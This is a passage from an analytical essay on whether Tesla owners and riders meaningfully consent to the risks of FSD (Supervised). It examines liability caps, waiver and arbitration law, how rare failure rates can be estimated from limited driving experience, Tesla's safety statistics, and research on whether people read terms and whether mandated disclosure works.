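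Families and their lawyers may see less of the data. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes Tesla's report on a Model Y that left an Alabama highway and killed Kayleigh Page, 29. The report showed that driver assistance was engaged, but parts of it were redacted. A company that defines misuse and controls much of the evidence has a considerable advantage in a dispute.

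### What early testers could tell others

Early FSD Beta testers also signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* confirmed the agreement's wording with several testers. They could post videos, but Tesla encouraged them to do so "responsibly and selectively" and reminded them that many people wanted the company to fail.

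In September 2021 the YouTuber Galileo Russell posted a video of a Tesla running beta driving software beneath Seattle's monorail. The car unexpectedly swerved right, across a crosswalk and towards several pedestrians. Russell braked and grabbed the wheel. He deleted the video after a clip spread online, explaining that Tesla didn't want testers to share everything because people took clips out of context. Most of the testers who refused interviews with Vice feared losing access to the beta rather than being sued.

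Tesla released no performance data for FSD Beta, so the testers' videos were the public's main evidence. Owners who joined later had to judge the feature from a sample chosen largely by enthusiasts, whom Tesla had asked to be selective. The testers themselves knew what they had seen and may have validly consented to continuing. The agreement did not cause all the selection, since another tester, Rafael Santoni, left at least 90% of his testing time unpublished because editing it was too much work. Confidentiality is also common in software testing, and a clip of one bad turn can mislead people about a program that changes every few weeks.

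### A ride for the fare or $100

Tesla also carries paying passengers in cars that run FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver. Under its *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, every rider, even a guest who never opened the app, accepts the terms by using the car. Tesla provides the ride "as is" and limits its total liability for any claim to the fare or $100, whichever is greater. If a court enforced that limit as written, a passenger who broke her back on an $18 ride could recover at most $100 from Tesla.

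Tesla sets the same $100 limit for Tesla Assist, a chatbot that answers questions about its products, and similar caps are common in the terms of other chatbots and agents. A wrong answer about a charging cable will usually cost less than that, but a car crash can leave someone needing care for life. The passenger also has less control than the owner of a supervised car, because someone else supervises it. Tesla asks riders not to distract the driver, and can suspend anyone who posts content showing a violation of its rules or misuse of the service.

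The "as is" disclaimer applies "to the fullest extent permitted by law", but the limit on damages has no such qualification. A rider would need to know a fair amount of law to work out how either term applies to an injury.

### How a tap becomes a contract

American courts decide whether people have made a contract mainly from what they did, not from what they privately understood. For an online agreement, the company usually has to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer has to do something that clearly shows agreement. A customer who could have read the terms but didn't is still bound by them. This legal standard is close to what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, and it doesn't require substantial understanding.

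Tesla's order page has often met this test. In Broadbelt (2024), a California judge found that a buyer had accepted arbitration, because Tesla's evidence showed that the page displayed a notice and a hyperlink before the buyer ordered (*Tentative Ruling*). An Orange County judge reached the same conclusion about Hugo Jarquin, who had bought a Model Y online, according to Daily Journal.

But a valid contract doesn't necessarily cover every dispute. Sepe-Wiesenfeld (2025), in *Tentative Ruling*, refused to apply the clause because the buyer had paid only a $100 fee under the order agreement, which covered ordering the car, not buying it. In Ventura County Superior Court's *Saeed Arjomand Bigdeli vs Tesla, Inc*, the judge found that Tesla's evidence didn't help show that the sale involved interstate commerce, which the federal law favouring arbitration requires.

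### What the law lets a user sign away

A valid contract can contain unenforceable terms. If a user is injured, the company can raise assumption of risk, the legal defence that the user knew of the danger and accepted it, either expressly or by implication.

In express assumption of risk, a person agrees beforehand, usually in writing, not to hold someone responsible for a danger. Skydiving companies and gyms rely on such waivers, and many American courts enforce them if the wording is clear. In implied assumption of risk, the person's conduct shows that they understood a specific danger and chose to face it. A driver who has seen FSD swerve twice at a junction and uses it there again fits this description fairly well, but one who has read only that the car may do the wrong thing fits it poorly, because the notice doesn't identify the danger. Implied assumption of risk traditionally defeated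 the whole claim, but in many states it now often only reduces damages.

Courts may also refuse to enforce an express waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the leading American case, Hugo Tunkl had signed a release when he entered a university hospital. It excused the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence if it had chosen them carefully. Tunkl was in great pain and sedated when he signed, but a jury decided that he knew or should have known what the document meant. The California Supreme Court accepted that finding but still held the release invalid because it affected the public interest.

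The court listed six signs of such an agreement, not all of which have to be present:

- The business is of a type suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public who qualifies.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining strength.
- It uses a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
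- The customer is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

FSD meets several of these conditions. Governments regulate cars heavily, and Tesla sells the feature to the public on standard, non-negotiable terms. But FSD is optional for most people, unlike the essential hospital care in *Tunkl*. An owner who relies on *Tunkl* therefore has a respectable argument against a waiver but might still lose.

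Product law is stricter about physical injury. Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model sales law that nearly every state has adopted, usually lets sellers exclude consequential damages, the further losses that follow from a breach of contract. If consumer goods injure someone, however, limiting these damages is "prima facie unconscionable", meaning that courts presume it unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. Tesla's subscription agreement excludes consequential damages without an exception for injury, but the section governs goods, and courts disagree about whether software sold by subscription counts as goods.

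Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies don't bar or reduce an otherwise valid product-liability claim against the seller of a new product for harm to persons. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes restatements to summarise the law, and courts often follow them, although they aren't binding. The rule covers claims for failure to warn and for design defect, which means that the product's design is itself unreasonably dangerous. The institute reasoned that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to trade away such claims fairly. It left open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could do so, perhaps through a group that negotiates for them, but an owner agreeing to terms on a touchscreen isn't in that position.

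Under section 65 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader can't use a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Under the same section, a person hasn't voluntarily accepted a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or notice, or by knowing about it. A British driver's tap on "I Understand" may show that the driver saw a warning, but agreeing to a disclaimer wouldn't by itself show that the driver voluntarily accepted the risk.

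Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 prevents companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people under the directive. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces contained a similar ban, but the new one expressly treats software as a product.

### Why unenforceable terms still matter

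Even when a liability cap cannot defeat an injury claim, the product's instructions may reduce the damages if the user ignored them. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility between the parties and reduces the injured person's damages in proportion. If a driver suffers $1 million of harm and a jury finds the driver 40% at fault for looking at a phone, the driver recovers $600,000. At 60% fault, the driver would recover $400,000 in some states and nothing in many others. The new European directive also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage.

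The warnings, the promise to stay attentive and the record of strikeouts can all help to prove that fault. They can also support a misuse defence, in which the maker argues that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen how the injured person used the product. But the same evidence may also weaken Tesla's defence, because a company that installs a camera and a penalty system plainly expects some drivers to stop watching. The *Restatement* adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Juries can weigh both sides' conduct and divide the blame, as the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did over a fatal Autopilot crash.

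Arbitration clauses change who hears a claim and how much the public learns. InsideEVs reports that a federal judge in California sent four owners' claims about Tesla's self-driving promises to arbitration, which stopped them from suing as a class. Another group got further, but *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that buyers of the self-driving package couldn't sue as a class. Without a class action, few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of one software package.

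*Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026) calls Tesla's arbitration clause "seemingly ironclad". The headline overstates the clause's reach, since some judges have refused to apply it and it does not normally bind a stranger whom the car injures. *Иски против Tesla не доходят до суда из-за одного пункта в договоре* (AOinform, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same report, states that Tesla quietly settled 920 consumer claims in ten years, twice as many as nine other large carmakers combined. In one case, 12 customers each had to bring a separate arbitration, and Tesla could withhold evidence it considered confidential.

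Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, calls arbitration a "black hole" because complaints effectively disappear into it, Legal Dive reports. This also affects consent, because the next buyer may want to know about a settled claim over a dangerous failure.

Buyers can avoid the clause by sending Tesla a letter with the car's identification number within 30 days of signing. Few know about this option or use it, according to plaintiffs' lawyers in *Tesla’s Direct Sales Model Helps It Thwart Customer Lawsuits* (2022).

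Terms can also discourage people from making a claim. An injured passenger who finds a limit of $100 may never ask a lawyer whether it is valid. Most people have no reason to know about *Tunkl* or the UCC, and the company has little incentive to tell them. It is hard to measure how often this happens because claims that nobody brings leave no record.

### The case for these terms

Some of these terms are useful. For example, Tesla tells drivers in the manual not to use FSD with a bike rack on the back of the car, which is a specific warning and easy to follow. Drivers also know things that a carmaker can't fully observe, such as how well they slept. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. When a driver is drowsy or has been drinking, that is usually the driver, and a clear statement of the driver's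 duties may prevent some crashes.

Arbitration also has merits, especially in disputes over money. *Tesla's Direct Sales Model Helps It Thwart Customer Lawsuits* reports that the American Arbitration Association, which administers Tesla's cases, says that its consumer cases take less than a third of the time a lawsuit takes in federal district court, and that it limits filing fees to $200. Tesla pays the association's remaining fees. Customers sometimes win. Electrek reports that an arbitrator ordered Tesla to refund $10,600 to an FSD buyer for breach of contract.

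Companies can also argue that limits on liability let useful products reach people sooner and at a lower price. If any early failure could lead to an enormous verdict, a company might hold back a feature that would prevent more crashes than it caused. Like Musk's defence of releasing Autopilot early, this argument depends on the feature being safer in ordinary use.

But Calabresi's argument also applies to Tesla. An owner can put down a phone, but can't repair software that swerves on an ordinary road, and Tesla can. Making Tesla pay for such failures gives it a reason to fix the fault or restrict where the feature works. A company could also keep its warnings and a clear division of duties without a $100 cap or an agreement that keeps testers from talking to journalists.

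## Whether anyone can know how often the feature fails

Dr. Spence could have told Jerry Canterbury that about 1% of operations like his lead to paralysis. Tesla's opt-in screen gives owners no such figure for FSD, and a single figure wouldn't be enough. To judge the risk, an owner needs to know the failure distribution, meaning how often the feature fails, under which conditions and how severely. An average failure rate counts a needless stop on an empty road the same as a swerve towards oncoming traffic, and it combines driving on a dry motorway at noon with driving through a wet junction at dusk.

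Most owners judge FSD by how it has driven for them. This works for frequent faults, such as picking the wrong lane before a familiar exit. Dangerous failures are much rarer, so one owner's experience reveals very little about how often they happen.

### What one driver can learn

Suppose a system fails seriously once every M miles on average, and that its failures are independent and come at a steady rate. The chance of driving m miles without a serious failure is then:

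P(no failure in m miles) = exp(−m/M)

For owners who drive 12,000 miles a year, the formula gives these results:

| Average distance between serious failures (M) | Owners who see no serious failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 miles | 99% |
| 100,000 miles | 89% |
| 10,000 miles | 30% |
| 4,000 miles | 5% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 miles would be very dangerous if nobody watched it. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data compiled by the company for European regulators, North American owners who drive manually with automatic emergency braking and similar aids have about one major collision in 2 million miles. (Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.) If every failure of the unwatched system caused a major collision, it would crash 20 times as often as those drivers. Yet 89% of its owners would go a year without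 a failure, and could truthfully tell their friends that it had never put them in danger.

The bottom row of the table illustrates the rule of three. If a system failed once every 4,000 miles, only 5% of owners would drive 12,000 miles without a failure. An owner who does so can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than one in 4,000 miles. In general, m failure-free miles rule out rates worse than three in m, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Sixty years without a failure, at 12,000 miles a year, would rule out only rates worse than one in 240,000 miles.

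Many owners have far less experience than that. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, divides the 6.4 billion miles that Tesla reported for FSD by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped with it and gets about 2,200 miles per car. Many of those cars' owners may never have used the feature, so active users will have driven more. But an owner who drove 2,200 miles without a failure could rule out only failure rates worse than about one per 730 miles.

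Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles of testing self-driving cars would need. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20% would take billions of miles.

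A company with millions of customers can collect data from billions of miles of driving. Tesla puts the total for FSD at more than 6.5 billion miles, so releasing the feature to the public largely solves the problem of scale that Kalra and Paddock described. But Tesla has that knowledge, and each owner has only a few thousand miles of experience to judge by.

### Why an average can mislead

The formula assumes a steady rate, but failures often cluster. Consider a made-up system that fails seriously once in 200,000 miles in clear conditions and once in 2,000 miles when the sun is low and shines into its cameras. Across all owners, 2% of miles are in low sun. The average rate is then:

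0.98/200,000 + 0.02/2,000 = about 1 in 67,000 miles

Now take a commuter who drives east in the morning and west in the evening, and who covers 20% of her miles in low sun. Her rate is:

0.80/200,000 + 0.20/2,000 = about 1 in 9,600 miles

The commuter faces seven times the average risk. Over a year of 12,000 miles, 84% of average owners would see no failure, compared with 29% of people who drive as she does. A company could truthfully tell her that the system fails once in 67,000 miles on average and still leave her badly misinformed. If it also told her about the sun's effect, she could switch the feature off when the sun is a problem, and her failure rate for the remaining miles would fall to one in 200,000.

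These numbers are hypothetical, but Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, and federal regulators are investigating crashes in reduced visibility. It is unclear how much the risk rises in those conditions, because Tesla acknowledges that it can't currently break down its fleet's collisions directly by weather, lighting, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation.

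Tesla can break them down by type of road. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025. An arterial is a main through road, an urban collector is a busier street within a town, and a local access road is typically residential.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Miles per major collision with FSD | Miles per major collision, manual with active safety aids | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
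| Highway | 63% | 8.5 million | 4.7 million | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 11% | 6.9 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 |
| Local access | 4% | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

Cars using FSD had major collisions five times as often per mile on local access roads as on highways. The ratio of 2.5 in the bottom row overstates FSD's advantage. It is higher than the ratio on three of the four types of road because owners use FSD mostly on highways, where everyone crashes less. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, the ratio would have been about 1.9, which is still a substantial difference in FSD's favour.

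A good record may not carry over to a new setting. In North America, Tesla's automatic emergency braking activated 73–84% less often per mile with FSD than in manual driving, which suggests fewer near misses. This advantage disappeared in tests on local access roads in Europe, with trained Tesla staff at the wheel. The brakes activated about 683 times per million miles with FSD, compared with 654 for customers driving manually. The FSD figure from Europe is very imprecise, as Tesla points out, because it comes from only 37 activations.

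### How software updates reset experience

Owners of a conventional car can spend several years learning how it behaves. Tesla changes FSD every few weeks or months, and each major version may fail in different places. If an owner drives 2,000 miles on one version without a failure, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about one per 670 miles. Miles driven on earlier versions are also some evidence, since versions have a lot in common, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much weight to give them.

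In general, updates seem to have made FSD safer. The rate of major collisions in Teslas using FSD on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025. But an update can improve average safety and still introduce new faults. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former data labelers, who annotated video from customers' cars to train the software. Two recalled that each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Screens in their Utah office displayed the miles driven between drivers' interventions, and one worker remembered the figure going "up and down like the stock market". Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

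A driver who has watched the car handle an awkward junction 50 times will relax there. After a software update, those 50 successes are weaker evidence than they seem that the car will handle it again.

Updates also limit what the company itself can know, since a version may be obsolete before it has covered enough miles to measure its failure rate. The rate of major collisions with FSD on local access roads rose from 0.53 per million miles in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.16 in October, the last month in Tesla's data. Tesla was moving from version 13 to version 14 at about that time. The rise might reflect the new software or the darker evenings, or it might be chance, since the October figure is based on only 15 collisions. European customers later received software from the version 14 branch, although most of the collision data Tesla compiled for European regulators came from earlier versions.

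### How people weigh rare events

Psychologists have studied how people make choices with this sort of thin evidence. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Among people who read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Another group learned the odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and watching the results, and only 28% took the certain loss.

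Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, and someone who tries the risky one seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Hertwig and Erev (2009) reviewed this and similar experiments and called the difference the description–experience gap. People who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to act as though it were less likely than it is.

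Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They gave beta testing as an everyday example of learning from experience, and again found that people choose differently when they learn the odds this way than when they read them. The largest cause of this gap was that people stopped sampling too soon, but some of it remained even when their samples matched the true odds.

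Pressing buttons for points is very different from driving a car. But if people misjudge a 10% risk after a handful of trials, they will probably do worse with a failure that happens once in tens of thousands of miles. An owner who trusts FSD after a year without a failure isn't foolish, because the evidence they have does look good. The same is true of people who use chatbots or agents for months before a serious error. More ordinary experience won't fix this, so owners need someone to tell them how often the feature fails.

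Companies could also cite this research as a reason to be cautious about publishing failure rates. If people overweight rare events that they read about, a published rate might scare them away from a feature that makes them safer. The better remedy is to print the risk of driving manually beside the failure rate.

### Tesla's comparison with human drivers

Tesla publishes collision rates that give users some idea of the odds. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, gives Tesla's American figures in July 2026 as one major collision in 5.5 million miles with FSD and one in 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety aids. Tesla's advertising has favoured larger multiples, which compare FSD with the average American driver. Tesla executives claimed in 2025 that FSD was ten times safer, and the company later lowered this to seven. The multiple was nine by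 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter highly critical of the company.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten considered the result misleading marketing. The biggest problem was that Tesla counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but counted crashes of other cars if a vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold.

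Even that figure comes from comparing newer cars with older ones. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, and nearly all carmakers added effective safety equipment in the years between. Most of the remaining advantage might come from the car's age and equipment.

Tesla defends the towing data as the federal source closest to its own definition of a major collision. It also makes the fair point that police never hear about many crashes, which makes the average driver look safer than they are. But the same federal data identify crashes in which airbags deployed, so Tesla could have made the closer comparison.

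Tesla is on firmer ground when it calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most valid one. This is the source of the 2.5 ratio, or 1.9 after allowing for types of road. Several problems remain, and most of them favour FSD:

- Drivers choose when to use FSD. If they take over in heavy rain or at confusing roadworks, the hardest miles count as manual driving.
- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the feature was on within the last five seconds. NHTSA uses 30 seconds for its crash reports, since a driver may take over too late to avoid a collision that the software set up.
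- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data.
- The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newest computer at the time, whereas the manual figures appear to include older cars.

Koopman concludes from Tesla's November 2025 report that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That seems a little too dismissive as a judgment of the more detailed European dashboard. An advantage that appears on every type of road, and that held while FSD's mileage grew more than fourfold, is some evidence of a real benefit, though it doesn't establish the benefit's size.

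Small samples are a further problem in Europe, where EV Wire counts about 70,000 users of FSD across five countries. IT之家 reports that they covered 41.9 million kilometres (26 million miles) of highway without a major collision, and that Tesla described this as 8.5 times safer than manual driving. By the rule of three, this record rules out a major-collision rate higher than about one per 8.7 million miles. Manual Tesla drivers had about one per 8.5 million miles on European highways in 2025. The record is therefore good evidence that supervised FSD is at least as safe as manual driving on these highways, but without any collisions to count, it can't show how many times safer.

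All these figures also measure the driver and the software together. If FSD makes a dangerous mistake and the driver corrects it in time, the collision rate does not include it. An owner who supervises about as well as other owners can use the rate to estimate their risk of a crash, but it gives them almost no idea how often they will have to correct the software, which is what they have agreed to do. A low collision rate could mean that FSD seldom makes mistakes, or that it makes many and alert drivers catch them. In the second case, FSD would become much more dangerous if drivers grew complacent.

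### Crash reports to the regulator

NHTSA collects crash reports independently of Tesla's marketing. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. In a letter to the agency published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal write that companies don't have to disclose how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. They add that the order omits near misses and traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus, and that Tesla, unlike other companies, routinely redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information.

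NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. It can serve that purpose reasonably well, because a cluster of similar crashes may expose a fault even if nobody knows the mileage. But without the mileage, a buyer can't use the crash reports to estimate the risk of using the feature.

Outsiders trying to calculate how often the feature fails have to estimate the missing mileage. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin and estimated that they had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers was one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, while the regulator's reports can include slighter contacts. With only 14 crashes, the robotaxi rate could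 also range from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 through chance alone.

The newsletter Motorhead makes the opposite kind of comparison, using crash counts. Between January and September 2026, Teslas with driver assistance on had 414 crashes off the highway in which an airbag deployed, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But it also reports that the share of FSD's miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. At Tesla's 2025 rates, this shift would raise the average rate of major collisions by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before on every type of road.

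### Waymo's figures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has shown that a developer can publish much better evidence. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reported in March 2026 that Waymo claims 90% fewer serious injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million driverless miles. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes of the same severity in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use, points out weaknesses in its data, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

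Waymo's system is also easier to evaluate. No customer can switch it off when the traffic gets difficult, and no driver is there to catch its mistakes, so the crash rate reflects the system's own performance. Its cars operate only in particular cities, which makes it easier to find comparable human drivers.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Tech Brew, wrote in early 2026 that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The risk of death is even harder to assess, because 127 million miles is less than half the distance that Kalra and Paddock said would be needed for a car that had never killed anyone.

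### What Tesla knows and what nobody knows

Users may not know how often FSD fails, either because nobody has measured it or because the company hides it. On Millum and Bromwich's account, an unmeasured risk need not invalidate their consent, but a hidden one may.

| What an owner might want to know | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| How far FSD drives, on average, between interventions | Tesla, whose former staff saw the figure on office screens |
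| What happened in each reported crash | Tesla and NHTSA, but the public sees redacted reports |
| How often drivers narrowly avoid pedestrians | Tesla has footage, but may not have a reliable count |
| How collisions vary with weather and light | Tesla says it can't yet break its fleet data down this way |
| How often the current version kills someone | Probably nobody, because deaths are too rare |
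| How the next update will fail | Nobody |

Former Tesla workers told Reuters that only one group within the company, informally known as the "trauma team", had permission to view most of the footage of near misses with pedestrians. Privacy may be part of the reason for the restriction, but a count of the clips wouldn't identify anyone.

Whether a failure rate is secret or simply unknown also depends partly on Tesla. The company can calculate the sun's position from the time and place of a drive, so with this much data it could probably estimate how glare affects its collision rate.

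Tesla has already shown that it can publish the kind of detail owners need. For its European dashboard, staff repeatedly drove routes in six cities using FSD and recorded each situation in which the safety driver had to step in. The driver stepped in at about one stop sign in 14 and one traffic light in 40, but at none of 1,181 encounters with trams. An average run of about 23 miles included nearly four failed tests, although a single takeover may have counted as more than one failure. Tesla chose the routes because they were hard and reported no safety-critical events, but an owner who had seen the results would know to watch the car closely at stop signs, which is much more useful than the manual's long list of situations in which something might go wrong.

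### The case for sharing the data

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads should have to share safety data through a trusted body. The argument starts from research ethics. A passenger can agree to ride in a test car, but the company can't ask everyone the car might meet. Emergency researchers can't ask unconscious patients either, and American rules allow some studies without individual consent if researchers consult the community and publish their results. Public authorities could approve road tests on a community's behalf, but only if companies give them enough information to judge the risk. Goedicke and colleagues admit that shared data are an imperfect proxy for consent.

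They also argue for disclosure on safety grounds. If one company's car mishandles a road layout, another's may well do the same, so a company that keeps a near miss secret leaves its competitors to discover the hazard. Makers of medical devices already have to report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports, so competitors and patients can read them. The argument concerns autonomous test vehicles, but it applies at least as well to a supervised feature, whose users have to catch the failures.

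Companies have reasonable objections. Driving data are expensive to collect and valuable to competitors. Intervention rates are also easy to misread, because nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones. Ranking companies by these rates might reward a company for encouraging its customers to step in later.

These arguments work better against releasing raw video or ranking companies than against releasing rates. In its letter, Senator Markey's office asks NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, numbers of vehicles, crash severity, road types, operating conditions and the methods behind any public claim about safety. None of this would let a competitor copy the software. An independent body could check the records in confidence. Companies could also report interventions that prevented a likely collision separately from those that only corrected a lane choice.

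The opt-in screen could give owners a summary so they wouldn't have to read the full data. It could show how often drivers of the current version have had to prevent a collision, on which roads and in what light, with "not yet known" wherever the version has been driven too few miles to tell.

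## What users read and believe

A failure rate on the opt-in screen would help only the owners who read it and remember it while driving. Even they might take in only part of the message. Some drivers know they are responsible for the car but doubt it will make a mistake, while others know it makes mistakes but not where. The best-known surveys include few questions about the situations in which a driver's system fails.

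### How many people read the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) describe using data from American households that had let a research company record every web page they visited and how long they stayed on it. They tried several definitions of a shopper, from someone who viewed two pages of a company's site to someone who began to check out, and the share who read the licence stayed at about 0.1–0.2%. They counted anyone who spent more than a second on the licence page as a reader, which probably exaggerates how much people read.

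They were testing a common argument against regulating standard terms, which is that if enough careful buyers reject bad terms, sellers have to offer decent terms to everyone, including careless buyers. One well-known example assumes that a third of buyers are informed. The researchers estimated that, with so few readers, a software company would do better to lose all of them than to add a single costly term in buyers' favour. Concern for reputation might still restrain sellers, but a Tesla buyer shouldn't assume that other buyers have checked the contract.

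The 2009 version left out companies that made customers click "I agree" to the licence during checkout, so it shows how rarely people seek out terms, not how they respond to terms they must accept before buying. But displaying the licence more prominently doesn't seem to help much. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that prominence had little effect on reading, and that people who did read a licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided it was.

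In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network invented for the study. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Even so, 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

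The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ". Yet in an earlier survey that the paper cites, 65% of people over 50 had said they read privacy policies, so people's own accounts are poor evidence of what they read.

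Participants in the second experiment had little reason to be careful, because they thought they were evaluating a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. A driver about to let a car steer itself has more reason to be careful, but probably shares the participants' motive for skipping the text. Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a participant who resented pages of policy when the site was "there to do something much more interesting". Drivers who want to try a self-driving feature probably feel the same way about the text that comes before it.

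People spend longer on a short text when they see it without having to click. In an experiment by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of people who got only a link to a policy agreed without opening it. Those who saw the 451-word text spent nearly a minute on it, about half the time a careful reading would take. Tesla's opt-in window also shows its text directly, so owners probably read more of it than of the order agreement. None of these experiments tested whether people would remember the text a month later.

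### Whether disclosure can work

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think evidence of this kind discredits mandated disclosure, the legal requirement that one party give information to another. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* includes informed consent in medicine among the failures, along with consumer contracts and loans. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014), which summarises their later book, distinguishes two problems. One is overload, where a single disclosure contains too much. The other is accumulation, where people meet so many disclosures that they couldn't master them all even if each one were excellent.

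Mortgages illustrate the second problem. An American regulator designed a simpler loan form that did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms, and no single agency can reduce that number much. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture that each new rule depletes a little more. Tesla owners receive fewer documents, but even a well-designed failure summary would compete for their attention with the contracts, the manual and the release notes.

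Their critics mostly accept the examples but reject the sweeping conclusion. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of what they say but calls the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad". He distinguishes static disclosure, which helps people choose among the products already on sale, from dynamic disclosure, which pushes sellers to improve those products. A rule that doesn't help people choose may still lead sellers to improve their products.

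The economist Ginger Zhe Jin gives examples of the second in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays on the book. When American water utilities had to report contaminants, large ones reduced their violations by 30–44%, although their customers could hardly switch to another supplier. Carmakers that had to disclose the rollover risk of SUVs began to measure it properly and adopted industry standards to reduce it. Jin also points out that a company that must disclose a problem can no longer say it didn't know about it.

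This is a good argument for making companies publish failure rates, even if few owners look at them, but it does not show that owners meaningfully consent to the risks. If Tesla fixed a dangerous junction manoeuvre because the published figures were embarrassing, its customers would be safer but would understand no more about the risks they had accepted.

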